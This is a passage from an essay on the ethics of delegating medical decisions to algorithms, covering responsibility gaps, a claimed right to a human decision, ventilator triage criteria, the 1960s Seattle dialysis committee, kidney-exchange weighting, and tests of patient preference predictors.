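Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its makers and operators may be unable to predict what it will do. Nobody can then fairly be blamed for the harm it causes. Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He considered blaming the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine itself, and found none of these satisfactory.

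In *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, Hirmiz (2024) gives the responsibility gap as one reason AI should not replace clinicians, although she accepts AI as an assistant. Lawmakers could make hospitals liable for whatever their systems do. That would compensate the patient's family, but it would not show that the hospital deserved blame for a mistake it could not have foreseen. The gap is still narrower than it first appears, because a hospital that knowingly puts an unpredictable system in charge of intensive care deserves blame for taking that risk, even though nobody may be to blame for the particular mistake.

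Susienka has a different objection, which liability rules cannot meet. She thinks something is missing even when the decision is correct and everyone knows whom to sue. In her examples, a doctor or judge already has a duty to the person concerned, and the problem is that they have passed it on.

### The proposed right to a human decision

Susienka concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and she would let public deliberation settle which ones. She names John Tasioulas and Aziz Huq as advocates of such a right, which is a fair description of Tasioulas but not of Huq.

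Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* gives the right to a human decision-maker as an example of the new human rights that Tasioulas, a legal philosopher at Oxford, is developing, though he does not use that phrase in his 2022 essay. In the essay he compares diagnosing cancer with sentencing criminals. Patients may care only that a diagnosis is accurate, and hardly at all whether a person or a machine made it. But he argues that a robot judge would sacrifice the ideal of reciprocity among fellow citizens, even if its sentences were less biased and more consistent than a human judge's. It would also have no share in human solidarity, and nobody could hold it accountable as they can a human judge.

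In Rana's case, the prognosis was like the diagnosis and the balance sheet like a court's sentence. But reciprocity among citizens is an ideal for courts and governments, and it may not apply between a doctor and a patient.

Tasioulas has another argument that applies more directly. Many practical questions have several acceptable answers and no best one, and he thinks this can be a good reason to leave them to human beings, who express and develop their characters by choosing. In medicine, however, this argument supports letting the patient choose. A doctor who picks one of two acceptable treatments without asking the patient denies them that choice just as a machine would.

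Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines the right to a human decision-maker at length in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and rejects it. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes him as finding every justification for the right inadequate. Huq writes about governments that grant benefits or impose burdens, so his arguments apply most directly to decisions such as how many hours of home care a disabled person receives.

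Huq takes one of his main examples from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and kept her from getting federal housing assistance until a conscientious person looked into the result. Huq objects to giving everyone in her position a right to appeal to a human, although her case seems to support one. He argues that people with bad claims will appeal too, that who appeals may depend more on wealth and education than on the merits of the case, and that human reviewers will overturn correct decisions as well as mistaken ones. He would rather spend the money on auditing and repairing the system, which also helps people who never appeal. This is a serious argument about the total number of errors, but repairs may take years, and Taylor needed somewhere to live in the meantime.

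Huq also questions whether a human decision is more dignified. A welfare applicant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who handles her case in minutes and may simply dislike her. A machine might spare her that. Susienka would presumably answer that the stranger has denied the applicant recognition respect, and that the remedy is a better official. They may both be right, since an applicant can prefer the machine to the officials she actually meets and still deserve better from them.

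Susienka and Huq disagree more sharply about statistics. Susienka says that a patient deserves a judgement about her own case, not a report on people who resemble her, and that probability tells us nothing about an individual. This is too strong, because doctors base their prognoses largely on what happened to similar patients. Huq limits the objection to decisions about blame. Suppose his laptop screen is blue 90% of the time. A friend who walks past and sees blue has evidence that depends on what the screen was showing, whereas Huq, who is out and knows only the percentage, does not. We may want the friend's kind of evidence before we blame someone. Doctors don't blame anyone when they give a prognosis, so on this view they can legitimately base it on statistics.

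Huq tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. The system making the decision would have to use sound training data and meet standards of due process, privacy and equality. This right would apply only where machines are suitable decision-makers. He thinks they are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, because he sees no reason to believe that they can make such decisions well. Huq, like Susienka, would therefore leave the decision about Rana to humans, but his reason could cease to hold if machines improved. The two would be more likely to disagree about home-care hours, at least where the law fixes the criteria in advance.

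### Whether anyone may weigh one life against another

Another appeal to dignity applies whether a human or an algorithm makes the decision. On this view, nobody may weigh one person's life against another's, and using a triage score means doing so.

The best-known legal statement of the idea is a judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court from 15 February 2006. A law passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers meant to use it as a weapon and there was no other way to stop them. The court struck the provision down, partly because of the constitution's limits on using the armed forces inside Germany and partly because the provision violated human dignity. The court reasoned that the state would treat innocent passengers and crew as objects without rights if it killed them to save people on the ground. It made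 no difference that the passengers would probably die within minutes anyway, because the constitution protects a short remaining life as fully as a long one. Huq cites the judgment as an application of Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means.

If this reasoning forbids ranking patients, it forbids humans as well as machines from doing so. The law allowed only the defence minister or a deputy from the cabinet to give the order to shoot. A named, accountable person would have made the decision, and would hardly have made it lightly, yet the court still held that the killing would violate the passengers' dignity. Anyone who relies on the judgment to oppose triage algorithms must also oppose a compassionate committee that ranks patients by the same criteria.

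This reasoning probably does not apply to ordinary triage, though. The air force would have killed the passengers, whereas a hospital that gives its last ventilator to one patient leaves another to die of his illness and does not use his death to save anyone. In December 2021 the same court accepted the likelihood of surviving the current illness as a criterion for allocating scarce treatment, but ordered the legislature to protect disabled people from discrimination in triage. A score that estimates who will survive can therefore be compatible with equal dignity. A score that gave less weight to a disabled patient's life would be much harder to defend, as would taking a ventilator away from someone who is using it.

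### A lottery for the last ventilator

Suppose a hospital has one ventilator left when two patients arrive together, both certain to die without it and equally likely to recover with it. The doctors draw lots. Step 2 seems to require someone to endorse the judgement that the winner should live and the loser die, but nobody has made that judgement, so nobody can endorse it. Yet a fair draw treats both patients with respect, perhaps more than letting a doctor choose after talking to them, because charm and connections cannot affect the result. People who refuse to weigh lives have a particular reason to favour a draw.

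Susienka considers a related objection about courts, that sending every defendant to an AI judge would treat them all as equals. She replies that it would treat them all the same but deprive each of recognition by the judge. If she said the same about the ventilator, she would have to condemn the lottery too. A better reply would be that what matters morally is the decision to hold the lottery. The doctors judge that the two patients have equal claims, accept that one will die as a result of the procedure they have chosen, and tell his family so.

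That reply is plausible, but accepting it means giving up the idea that a human must select the patient. A random-number generator could make the draw and its output could take effect at once. That would be delegation at the highest level, although the generator would use no facts about the patients beyond their eligibility. The lottery does not justify triage scores in the same way, because a score, unlike a fair draw, depends on a judgement about each patient. That judgement may be mistaken, and the patient can reasonably want someone to answer for it.

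The lottery also shows that a responsibility gap is troubling only where there may have been a mistake or a wrong. When a patient loses a fair draw and dies, nobody is to blame, and nobody thinks that someone should be.

Lotteries save fewer lives than ranking does when patients' chances differ. Suppose there are a hundred pairs of patients, with one ventilator for each pair. In each pair, one patient has an 80 percent chance of surviving with the ventilator, the other has a 10 percent chance, and neither would survive without it. Drawing lots would save about 45 people, whereas always choosing the patient with the better chance would save about 80. Someone who thinks those 35 lives justify abandoning the lottery has accepted ranking patients, and then has to decide who or what should rank them.

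### An indifferent or prejudiced doctor

If patients had a right only to a human decision, a hospital could satisfy it by providing a bad doctor. Suppose an indifferent doctor signs the order to withdraw treatment without opening the notes, and a prejudiced one signs it because he has a low opinion of people like the patient. Even if withdrawal is the right decision in both cases, both doctors act wrongly by Susienka's argument, because neither took the patient's life seriously. This is a strength of the argument, because someone who judged only by outcomes would find nothing wrong.

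Purves, Jenkins and Strawser use a similar case. They imagine a racist soldier who enlists in a just war and kills only legitimate targets, but does so out of hatred. They argue that an autonomous weapon, like the racist, cannot act for the right reasons. But the soldier despises the people he kills, while the weapon has no attitude to them. Most patients would probably rather receive a correct decision from a machine that had no attitude to them than from a doctor who despised them. If those are the only choices, using the machine shows patients more respect, unless its developers trained it on the prejudiced doctor's records.

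Solove and Matsumi (2024) warn against concluding that machines should replace flawed people. They argue that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what is quantifiable, which changes the nature of the decision. For example, if a program with no field for what a patient says about her pain replaces a prejudiced doctor, it decides a different question rather than the same question without the prejudice. Language models can read what she says, so the warning applies less to them than to a numerical score, but they may still not weigh her words properly.

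Susienka argues that we should invest in better people instead of giving up on them. That is good advice for medical schools, but it does not help a patient whose doctor is prejudiced now. The example of the prejudiced doctor does not refute her standard or her point about accountability, since the patient's family can demand the doctor's reasons and have him disciplined. But it does show that a decision is not respectful merely because a human made it. The patient is owed a conscientious decision-maker, and a hospital that cannot provide one does not meet that obligation just by providing a human.

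### A patient who asks for the machine

Suppose a woman whose doctors have dismissed her symptoms for years writes an advance directive. She wants a particular model to decide whether her treatment continues if she loses capacity, and she does not want her doctors or brother to overrule it. Her preference is understandable. Huq mentions reports that people found the therapy program Woebot easy to talk to because they did not feel judged. That is only weak evidence about grave decisions, since telling a program about a bad week is very different from letting it end one's treatment.

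Susienka anticipates patients like this. She accepts that someone who has experienced biased treatment might prefer an AI decision, and she does not want to prevent people from having one. But she thinks such preferences should make us ask what has gone wrong. In a 2021 poll, more than half of Europeans supported replacing some of their legislators with AI, and she suspects that mistrust between people is part of the reason.

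If the right to a human decision belongs to the patient, she can presumably waive it. A doctor who then let an algorithm decide would be carrying out her choice, made knowing what it might mean for her life. Overriding that choice for the sake of her dignity would treat her considered judgement as worthless. Some people hold that nobody can waive their own dignity, but they would have to explain how a machine's decision degrades her if she knowingly asked for it.

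The waiver does not answer Susienka's argument about the people who delegate. Doctors who followed many such directives might lose the habit of making these judgements, leaving fewer people able to decide well for patients who want a human decision. That gives the hospital a stronger reason to keep its doctors in practice than to refuse this woman's directive, since she did not cause the problem and her doctors gave her grounds for mistrust.

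A patient can waive only her own claim to a human decision-maker. She can accept a model's decision about whether her own treatment is still worth continuing. But if she and another patient both need the last ventilator, the other patient, who has waived nothing, has as strong a claim to a human decision as she had.

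## The argument that delegation is safe when the criteria are well specified

A hospital could answer the patient who has waived nothing by publishing its rule for who gets the last ventilator. She would know before she fell ill which factors counted and how much, and a program would apply the rule to her as it did to everyone else. On this view, people make the moral decisions when they set the criteria. If they do that carefully and in public, it matters little whether a clerk or a computer applies them. Defenders of the view can point to what happens when nobody specifies the criteria. A notorious example is a committee that met in Seattle in the early 1960s.

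### The Seattle committee

In 1960 Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, devised a plastic tube that stayed in a patient's arm, so that nurses could repeatedly connect the patient to an artificial kidney. Until then permanent kidney failure had always been fatal. The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in 1962 with three beds and could take at most 12 patients, but 60 people needed a place, according to University of Washington Magazine's *A stroke of genius saved countless lives with dialysis*. The county medical society appointed seven unpaid, anonymous citizens to choose among them: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon.

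The journalist Shana Alexander (1962) described the committee's work in *Life* magazine. Doctors first screened out anyone medically unsuitable. They advised the committee to reject children and people over 45, but gave no other guidelines. "We really dumped it on them," one of the doctors said. The members decided to consider only residents of Washington State, whose taxes had helped to pay for the research. They then listed the factors they would weigh, including age, sex, number of dependants, income, net worth, education, occupation and "future potential", but did not say how much each should count.

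Alexander used the members' memories to reconstruct a meeting at which they had to choose two of five candidates. The surgeon was impressed that a small businessman was active in his church, which he took as a sign of character. The lawyer replied that faith would also help the man to endure a lingering death. *What Scribner Wrought* (Sanford, 2010) recounts that the banker suggested ruling out a chemist and an accountant because they had already provided for their families, and that the state official objected that this would penalise people for being provident. The labour leader thought a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than a widow with six. After an hour and a half they chose the businessman and an aircraft worker who had six children.

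In a 1967 law review article that Sanford quotes, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier accused the committee of judging people by a "middle-class suburban value system". They wrote that the Pacific Northwest was no place "for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". Some committee members also had doubts. The state official told Alexander that they were making life-or-death decisions "on a virtually intuitive basis", and the banker did not think he had the right to choose one person over another.

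Doctors who chose patients alone were no better. *Harveian Oration 2025*, a lecture on the history of kidney medicine, reports that Shaldon, who ran an early dialysis programme in London, thought the best candidates had a stable marriage, their own home, private transport and a sufficient income. Such judgments persist. In the interviews for *Ethical dilemmas in prioritizing patients for scarce radiotherapy resources*, half the participants said that a patient's social value does or should affect who gets treatment. One physician admitted that he would choose a mother of five over a single man who drank and smoked heavily, even if the man had a better chance of a cure.

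### What published criteria would have changed

If the Seattle members had fixed a weight for each factor and let a program add them up, church work would have counted the same way for every candidate, or not at all. Alexander joked that anyone planning to apply should father many children, throw away his money and fall ill when few other men were dying of the same disease. Fixed weights would have partly solved the last problem. A candidate's score would no longer have depended on who else applied that month, but whether it was high enough still would have.

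Outsiders could also have challenged specific criteria. In 1961 nobody could complain that the committee favoured churchgoers, because it met in private. *Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness* describes a very different arrangement in South Africa's Western Cape, which also had too few dialysis places. Doctors, laypeople, ethicists, lawyers, kidney patients, hospital managers and social workers drafted the guidelines together. The provincial health department adopted them, patients can appeal, and the drafters promised to revise the criteria as new evidence arrived. The guidelines sort patients into three priority categories by medical and social factors, so they still contain social judgements, but these are now written down.

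In the Western Cape, however, a committee of people does the sorting. Consistency and publicity come from the rule, so a human committee that follows it gets most of both. A machine has the further advantages that it doesn't get tired and can't be swayed by a well-written case history. The latter was a real worry in Seattle, where each candidate's own physician wrote the summary and some physicians wrote better than others. But using a trained model may sacrifice publicity if nobody can tell which factors it uses and how much each one counts.

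Delegation can also relieve the people at the bedside. More than a third of the kidney specialists surveyed for *Bedside rationing and moral distress in nephrologists in sub-Saharan Africa* reported having to choose which patients got dialysis. The Seattle committee existed partly to spare doctors this choice. Its surgeon told Alexander that he slept better after a committee case than after deciding one of his own. No machine was involved, so the relief must have come from sharing the choice with six others and knowing the candidates only by number. Even so, when he heard that a patient the committee had passed over had died, he wondered whether they had chosen the wrong man.

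Finally, a published rule moves responsibility to whoever set it. A doctor in the Western Cape can tell a family that the health department adopted the criteria, and the family can direct their anger at the department, which can change the rule for everyone. This is a good answer to the worry that algorithms leave nobody responsible, but it does not clear the doctor completely. Batôt and Belli (2025), in *Algorithmic care*, apply the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer's ethics to end-of-life medicine. They think algorithms can help doctors foresee suffering and discuss it with patients earlier. But in Singer's view doctors answer for the foreseeable results of what they do or fail to do, and a standard protocol must not dilute that, so a doctor who sees that the rule is about to produce a senseless death can't simply point to the health department.

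### Danaher's defence of responsibility gaps

John Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, makes the bolder claim that it is sometimes better if nobody is responsible. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict so that nobody can meet them all and none cancels the others. One of his main examples is the allocation of ventilators early in the COVID-19 pandemic. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A man who thinks he married on a Friday drops that belief when he learns it was a Saturday. A man who wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York still wants New York after he chooses Aruba. Williams thought moral conflicts resemble the second case. A doctor who can save only one of two patients still feels an obligation to the other.

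Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. People can persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, which he calls illusionism. They can delegate the choice. Or they can make it themselves and live with the guilt and blame, which he calls responsibilisation. All three have drawbacks. Delegating to other people may concentrate the distress on them, as happens to content moderators who look at traumatic posts so that other users need not. Machines feel no distress, at least at present. Delegating a tragic choice to a machine therefore spares everyone this distress, but only if people do not then trace the result back to somebody they can blame.

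Danaher limits the claim to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to think reliable, and he warns that people who delegate too often may lose the capacity for moral judgement. He also considers Ezio Di Nucci's objection that managers who let a machine divide up a health budget remain as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the outcome is painful. For example, two farmers who cannot agree how to split a field may be right to go to an arbitrator, and the arbitrator's ruling isn't their doing. He adds that nobody deserves blame for the outcome of a tragic choice, even without delegation.

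That last reply works where neither choice would be wrong, but Danaher accepts that a lottery would often do as well in those cases. He wants machines mainly for cases with many unequal considerations, where a mistaken answer gives the losing patient a legitimate complaint. There may be cases in between, with several acceptable answers and some unacceptable ones. A machine could choose among the acceptable answers without anyone feeling guilty about its choice, but people would still be responsible for ruling out the unacceptable ones. Danaher therefore makes a better case that bedside doctors should suffer less guilt than that nobody should be responsible.

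The argument that algorithms can relieve people of the burden of tragic choices also conflicts with the case for public criteria. Some defenders of algorithms argue that writing a program forces people to state trade-offs that human decision-makers usually leave vague. Danaher admits that this could make tragic choices more burdensome, because somebody has to decide explicitly how much each consideration counts. He replies that designers can build systems whose trade-offs nobody can read, and that this may sometimes be preferable for tragic choices. But a patient who cannot find out how the system weighed her claim cannot challenge that weighing. A hospital can relieve its doctors with either design, but if it publishes the trade-offs, the people who set them still carry the burden.

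### Turning opinions into weights

One way to set the trade-offs is to ask the public. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, worked through every step of this for kidney exchanges. These serve patients who have a willing donor, such as a spouse, whose kidney they cannot use. Each donor gives a kidney to a patient in another pair, and the donor's own partner receives one in return, sometimes through a loop of several pairs. Finding the best set of swaps is too hard by hand, so exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use algorithms.

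Several sets of swaps would often help the same number of patients. Suppose one patient with blood type A has a donor of type B, and two patients with type B have donors of type A. Only one of the two type B patients can swap, and an ordinary algorithm picks between them arbitrarily. Freedman and colleagues wanted to break such ties based on what people consider morally relevant.

The researchers first asked 100 people which attributes a policy for allocating kidneys morally ought and ought not to consider. Respondents named age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. Health behaviour, such as drinking, and general health came next, well ahead of whether the patient had dependants. The researchers then described eight imaginary patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before the diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer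 in remission. Another 289 people chose between the patients in all 28 possible pairs. They picked the healthy 30-year-old infrequent drinker 94 percent of the time and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission 6.4 percent.

To turn these choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. Each patient profile *i* has a score *p*, and the model estimates the scores that best fit the choices people made:

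probability of choosing *i* over *j* = *pᵢ* / (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*)

The favourite profile, a healthy young patient who drinks lightly, scored 1, and the same patient with cancer in remission scored 0.236. The model therefore predicts that someone choosing between them will pick the healthy one about 81 percent of the time, since 1 / 1.236 is 0.81. The score measures how reliably people prefer one patient, so a slight preference that everyone shares would produce a very high score. As the researchers point out, a score about four times as high doesn't mean that saving the healthy patient is four times as important.

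For this reason they used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of patients it can match, then chooses the set of swaps with the highest total score among those that match that many. In simulations of five years of daily matching, the ordinary and the adapted algorithm each matched about 62 percent of patients. The ordinary one treated all eight profiles alike, but the adapted one matched the most favoured profile nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Nearly all the difference was among patient-donor pairs who were hard to match, for example because the patient had blood type O. The exact scores hardly mattered, since evenly spaced numbers in the same order gave much the same matches.

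Even as a tie-breaker, the priority order could decide whether a 70-year-old with type O blood who used to drink heavily gets a kidney. That order came from online workers who took seven minutes on average to finish the survey. Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using it. They say that the workers may not represent the population, that a real system would need more than two ages, and that whoever sets the priorities should hear from doctors, patients and donors. The study shows that the method works technically. It also shows how many moral choices were left to the researchers, who decided, defensibly, to keep three attributes and to forbid the algorithm from giving up two transplants for the sake of one favoured patient.

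### What fitted weights miss

Three of the five researchers later helped to investigate whether such models capture how people think about these choices. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public, who imagined sitting on a hospital committee and explained aloud which of two patients should get a kidney.

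The usual model multiplies each attribute by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Many participants said they did roughly this, but they could say only that one attribute mattered more than another, not by how much. Their reasoning also did not fit fixed weights, under which a second child adds as much to a patient's claim as the first. One participant disagreed, reasoning that losing a parent is an enormous suffering whether it happens to one child or two. Others ignored waiting time until it approached five years, when they understood that death on dialysis became a serious risk. For some, children mattered only if they were young, and one person gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar. A list of rules can represent such thresholds, but Keswani and colleagues think that covering every situation might take an impossibly large number of rules, and a different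 set for each person.

Participants also disagreed, splitting 14 to 6 over one pair of patients and 12 to 8 over another. Four changed their minds about what was relevant while talking. One had said that a patient's future working hours should not matter, then found himself using them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be. A model fitted to his first answer would have kept applying a view he no longer held.

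Twenty people discussing imaginary patients cannot show how common any of this is, and the reasons people give may not be what moved them. Some of what a model leaves out is also not worth keeping. An official who counts a small difference in waiting time on Monday and ignores it on Tuesday treats like cases differently. Someone might therefore defend simple weights because they are cruder than human judgement. That is reasonable, but it justifies the weights by their clarity and fairness, so it no longer helps to say that they reproduce what people think. A neural network might predict people's choices more accurately, but it would lack that clarity.

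### One ventilator and three patients

In this invented example, every prediction is correct, but the decision still depends heavily on the criterion. A hospital has one free ventilator and three patients who need it. Patient C is disabled. The last column shows each patient's gain in survival multiplied by the years they can then expect to live.

| Patient | Survival with ventilator | Survival without | Gain in survival | Years then expected | Life-years gained |
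|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 50 | 15.0 |
| B | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 12 | 6.0 |
| C | 70% | 10% | 60 points | 26 | 15.6 |

If the rule is to give the ventilator to the patient most likely to survive on it, B gets it. If the rule is to give it to the patient whose chance of survival it raises most, C gets it. C also gets it, by a narrow margin, if the rule is to gain the most years of life.

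Now suppose the hospital applies a quality weight, a factor between 0 and 1 that counts a year of life in worse health as less than a full year. Health economists often derive such weights by asking people how much life they would give up to avoid a condition. If they consider ten years with the condition as good as six in full health, the weight is 0.6. This weight reduces C's 15.6 life-years to 9.4, so A gets the ventilator. Even a very mild discount would be enough, since A overtakes C at any weight below about 0.96.

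One of these disagreements is partly a mistake. A hospital that wants to save as many lives as possible should not choose the patient with the highest chance of survival on the ventilator, because that patient, B, has a fair chance without it. Giving it to B leads to 1.0 expected survivors among the three (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1), while giving it to C leads to 1.1. Writing the criteria down makes such errors easier to find.

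No calculation can determine which criterion to use. Gain in survival counts each life saved equally, however long it lasts, whereas life-years favour people with more time ahead. Both criteria give the ventilator to C, but if C's family declined, it would go to B under the first and to A under the second. More accurate predictions could change who wins under a given criterion, but they would not settle the choice between criteria. If C could expect 24 years instead of 26, for example, A would win on life-years.

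The quality weight is the hardest to justify. If C were choosing between two treatments for herself, a weight could express how she would trade a longer life against a healthier one. But here the hospital uses other people's answers to lower her priority relative to A's. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because a person who already has the misfortune of a disability then loses priority for treatment as a result. C might also think her life is far better than 0.6 suggests, as many disabled people do. Disability law may forbid the discount.

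Leaving out quality of life would still be a moral choice, because the hospital would then be counting every year of life equally, even a year of severe and permanent pain. That choice decides whether A or C gets the ventilator. It may be the right one, and it need not imply that all lives go equally well, since the hospital may simply think that it has no business comparing them. Calling the criteria "medical" doesn't remove the moral choice either, because ranking people by their chance of survival is a moral decision, even though the chance itself is a medical fact. *Should We Reject Donated Organs on Moral Grounds* describes interviewees who regarded medical criteria as objective and moral ones as matters of opinion, and argues that this distinction fails.

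Whoever specifies the criteria therefore makes the moral choice, deciding that C's years count for less before the program selects A.

### Whether it is enough that people chose openly

Defenders of delegation can accept this and say that it supports their argument. Human beings made the moral choice, and made it openly. They had time to think and hear objections, unlike a doctor with three patients and one ventilator. Because they did not know who A, B and C would be, they could not favour a friend or punish a drinker. If they chose badly, everyone can see what they chose. The Seattle committee made its moral choices case by case, and nobody outside the room could correct them.

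This is the best reply available, and it makes delegation much easier to defend when its conditions hold, but often they do not. Freedman and colleagues note that most working kidney exchanges already weight possible transplants, and that committees often set these weights in an opaque and ad hoc way. Even when a committee chooses a weight openly, the doctors who later rely on the ranking may not see it. If the intensive-care screen shows only that A ranks first, the doctor may not know that C would have ranked first without the discount, and then she can't tell C's family what they would need to know to object.

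The people who set the rule also know more than the reply implies. They may not know C, but a disabled person knows in advance that a quality weight below 1 will count against her, and someone in good health has reason to expect that it will help him. A drafting group with no disabled members can therefore be fully open and still choose a rule that disadvantages others. Including kidney patients, as the Western Cape did, is a partial remedy, because they can make the other members explain their choices even if they lose the vote.

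### Cases the criteria did not foresee

Even people who draft a rule openly and fairly cannot anticipate everyone it will apply to. The Seattle committee decided to take only state residents, which eliminated its first candidate, a doctor's wife from a neighbouring state. Its strictest exclusions later ruled out Caroline Helm, a local high-school student. According to Northwest Kidney Centers' *Magic moment*, the committee turned her down because she was under 18 and because lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body, had caused her kidney failure. The doctors who proposed the rule against children had understandable fears that the treatment would terrify a child and that the diet might stop her from growing. They were presumably not thinking of a teenager who was nearly an adult.

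A program that refers unusual cases to a person would not have helped Helm. Her age and diagnosis were exactly what the committee had to look for under the rule, so a program would have rejected her without flagging her case as uncertain. Somebody with the power to make exceptions, whether or not they are called mercy, has to review ordinary refusals as well to catch such cases.

Reviews take time, but *What if some patients are more “important” than others?* suggests that the digital tools that spread during the pandemic could now bring a committee together fast enough to decide about ventilators. That seems plausible when doctors have a few hours, but not when they have minutes. Exceptions can also bring back favoritism, since a panel that may depart from the rule for any reason may soon do so for churchgoers. It would be safer to make the panel write down its reason and apply it to everyone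 else in the same position, so that each exception improves the rule.

Helm survived because Scribner refused to accept the committee's answer. He could not give her a bed at the centre, so he asked colleagues at the university for another solution, and she became the first patient to have dialysis at home. Home treatment then freed so many beds that the committee dissolved in 1967. Better weights could have changed which candidates got beds at the centre, but they would not have led anyone to look for a way to treat patients without a bed there.

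## Tests of whether algorithms can predict what patients would choose

A rule for allocating scarce beds requires a choice between disputed criteria. A decision about a single unconscious patient seems easier to specify, because the only criterion under substituted judgement is what the patient would have chosen. Harish Rana's family and judges had to guess what he would have chosen, whereas a preference predictor would estimate it from data. In the few tests so far, predictors have been about as accurate as relatives or slightly better, but it is much less clear that following their predictions would lead to better decisions.

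### How researchers measure accuracy

Researchers test predictions on volunteers who can still make their own medical decisions. Accuracy is the percentage of a volunteer's hypothetical choices that a relative or a model predicts correctly. In one scenario, a stroke has left the volunteer in a coma and dependent on a breathing machine, and after a few months she is unlikely to wake. The volunteer says whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped.

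*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a review of 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices, covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin assigned by law, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate than either group.

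The review also found that surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate, but other evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which earlier discussion was associated with more accurate predictions, and a 1997 study in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about her values. It also reports levels of agreement from 33 to 100 percent, with a median of 71, so the 68 percent figure is an average over very different tasks.

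An accuracy of 68 percent is better than a coin toss, but a guess based only on what most people want would also beat a coin toss. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that makes this kind of guess. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1 percent chance of surviving with the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that they don't want it if the chance is lower. They based the rule on opinion surveys, including one in which 75 percent of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

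In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule matched patients' answers 78.5 percent of the time and surrogates did so 78.4 percent of the time. Both figures are above 68 percent, probably because these scenarios were easier. The rule used no information about the patient, yet on average it did as well as people who had known the patient for decades. However, it gives the same answer for everyone in the same scenario, so it is wrong about every person whose wishes are unusual, while a daughter might know that her father's wishes are unusual.

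### From population surveys to a "digital psychological twin"

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler turned this idea into a detailed proposal in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes how it would work. Researchers would survey a large population about their age, religion, education, health, values and treatment preferences. A statistical model would then compare an incapacitated patient with the people surveyed and estimate how likely she was to want a given treatment.

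Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use the estimate. It could inform the discussion between doctors and relatives, serve as a weak default that doctors follow unless the surrogate objects, or serve as a strong default that they follow unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values. Because a default takes effect unless someone intervenes, both defaults delegate more than a system whose output needs someone's approval. A later proposal would go further by giving a machine-learning system the authority to decide for patients who have no legally authorised surrogate.

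Some critics objected to predicting a patient's choices from facts that are not particular to her, such as her age and religion. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) responds by proposing a predictor personalised to the patient. It describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A population model might predict that most young women like her would refuse tube feeding, whereas a personalised one might predict from her own writing that she would want it to continue.

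Developers would build it by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further on a smaller body of text. The text could include S's emails, blog posts, medical records and questionnaire answers, or her choices in a game designed to reveal how she makes trade-offs. Doctors and relatives could then question this "digital psychological twin" about the treatment at issue. It would also estimate how certain S was of her preferences and how she would have wanted others to decide for her.

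The 2024 proposal claims that the predictor would need to be only somewhat more accurate than surrogates, whose accuracy it describes as close to chance. Critics replied that a small gain might not justify the cost or the intrusion into people's private data, and that a tool for settling family disputes should clearly outperform the family. In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues concede that the case for the predictor is strongest if it is significantly more accurate than surrogates, but add that even an equally accurate one could help patients who have nobody to speak for them. They had not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype, so the evidence so far comes from related systems.

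### The Swiss resuscitation study

Two of the critics, Starke and Jox, had warned that a language model might reproduce the majority views in its training data as if they were the patient's own. They and their colleagues then built a different kind of predictor, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (*NEJM AI*, 2025). They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of health and ageing to predict whether each participant would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped.

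The researchers trained three models. A simple one used demographic data, a clinical one used information likely to be in hospitals' electronic records, and a personalised one used richer information about the participant's preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained each model on four fifths of the participants and tested it on the remaining fifth. The highest average accuracy was 70.6 percent. All three models predicted participants' answers more accurately than their partners did.

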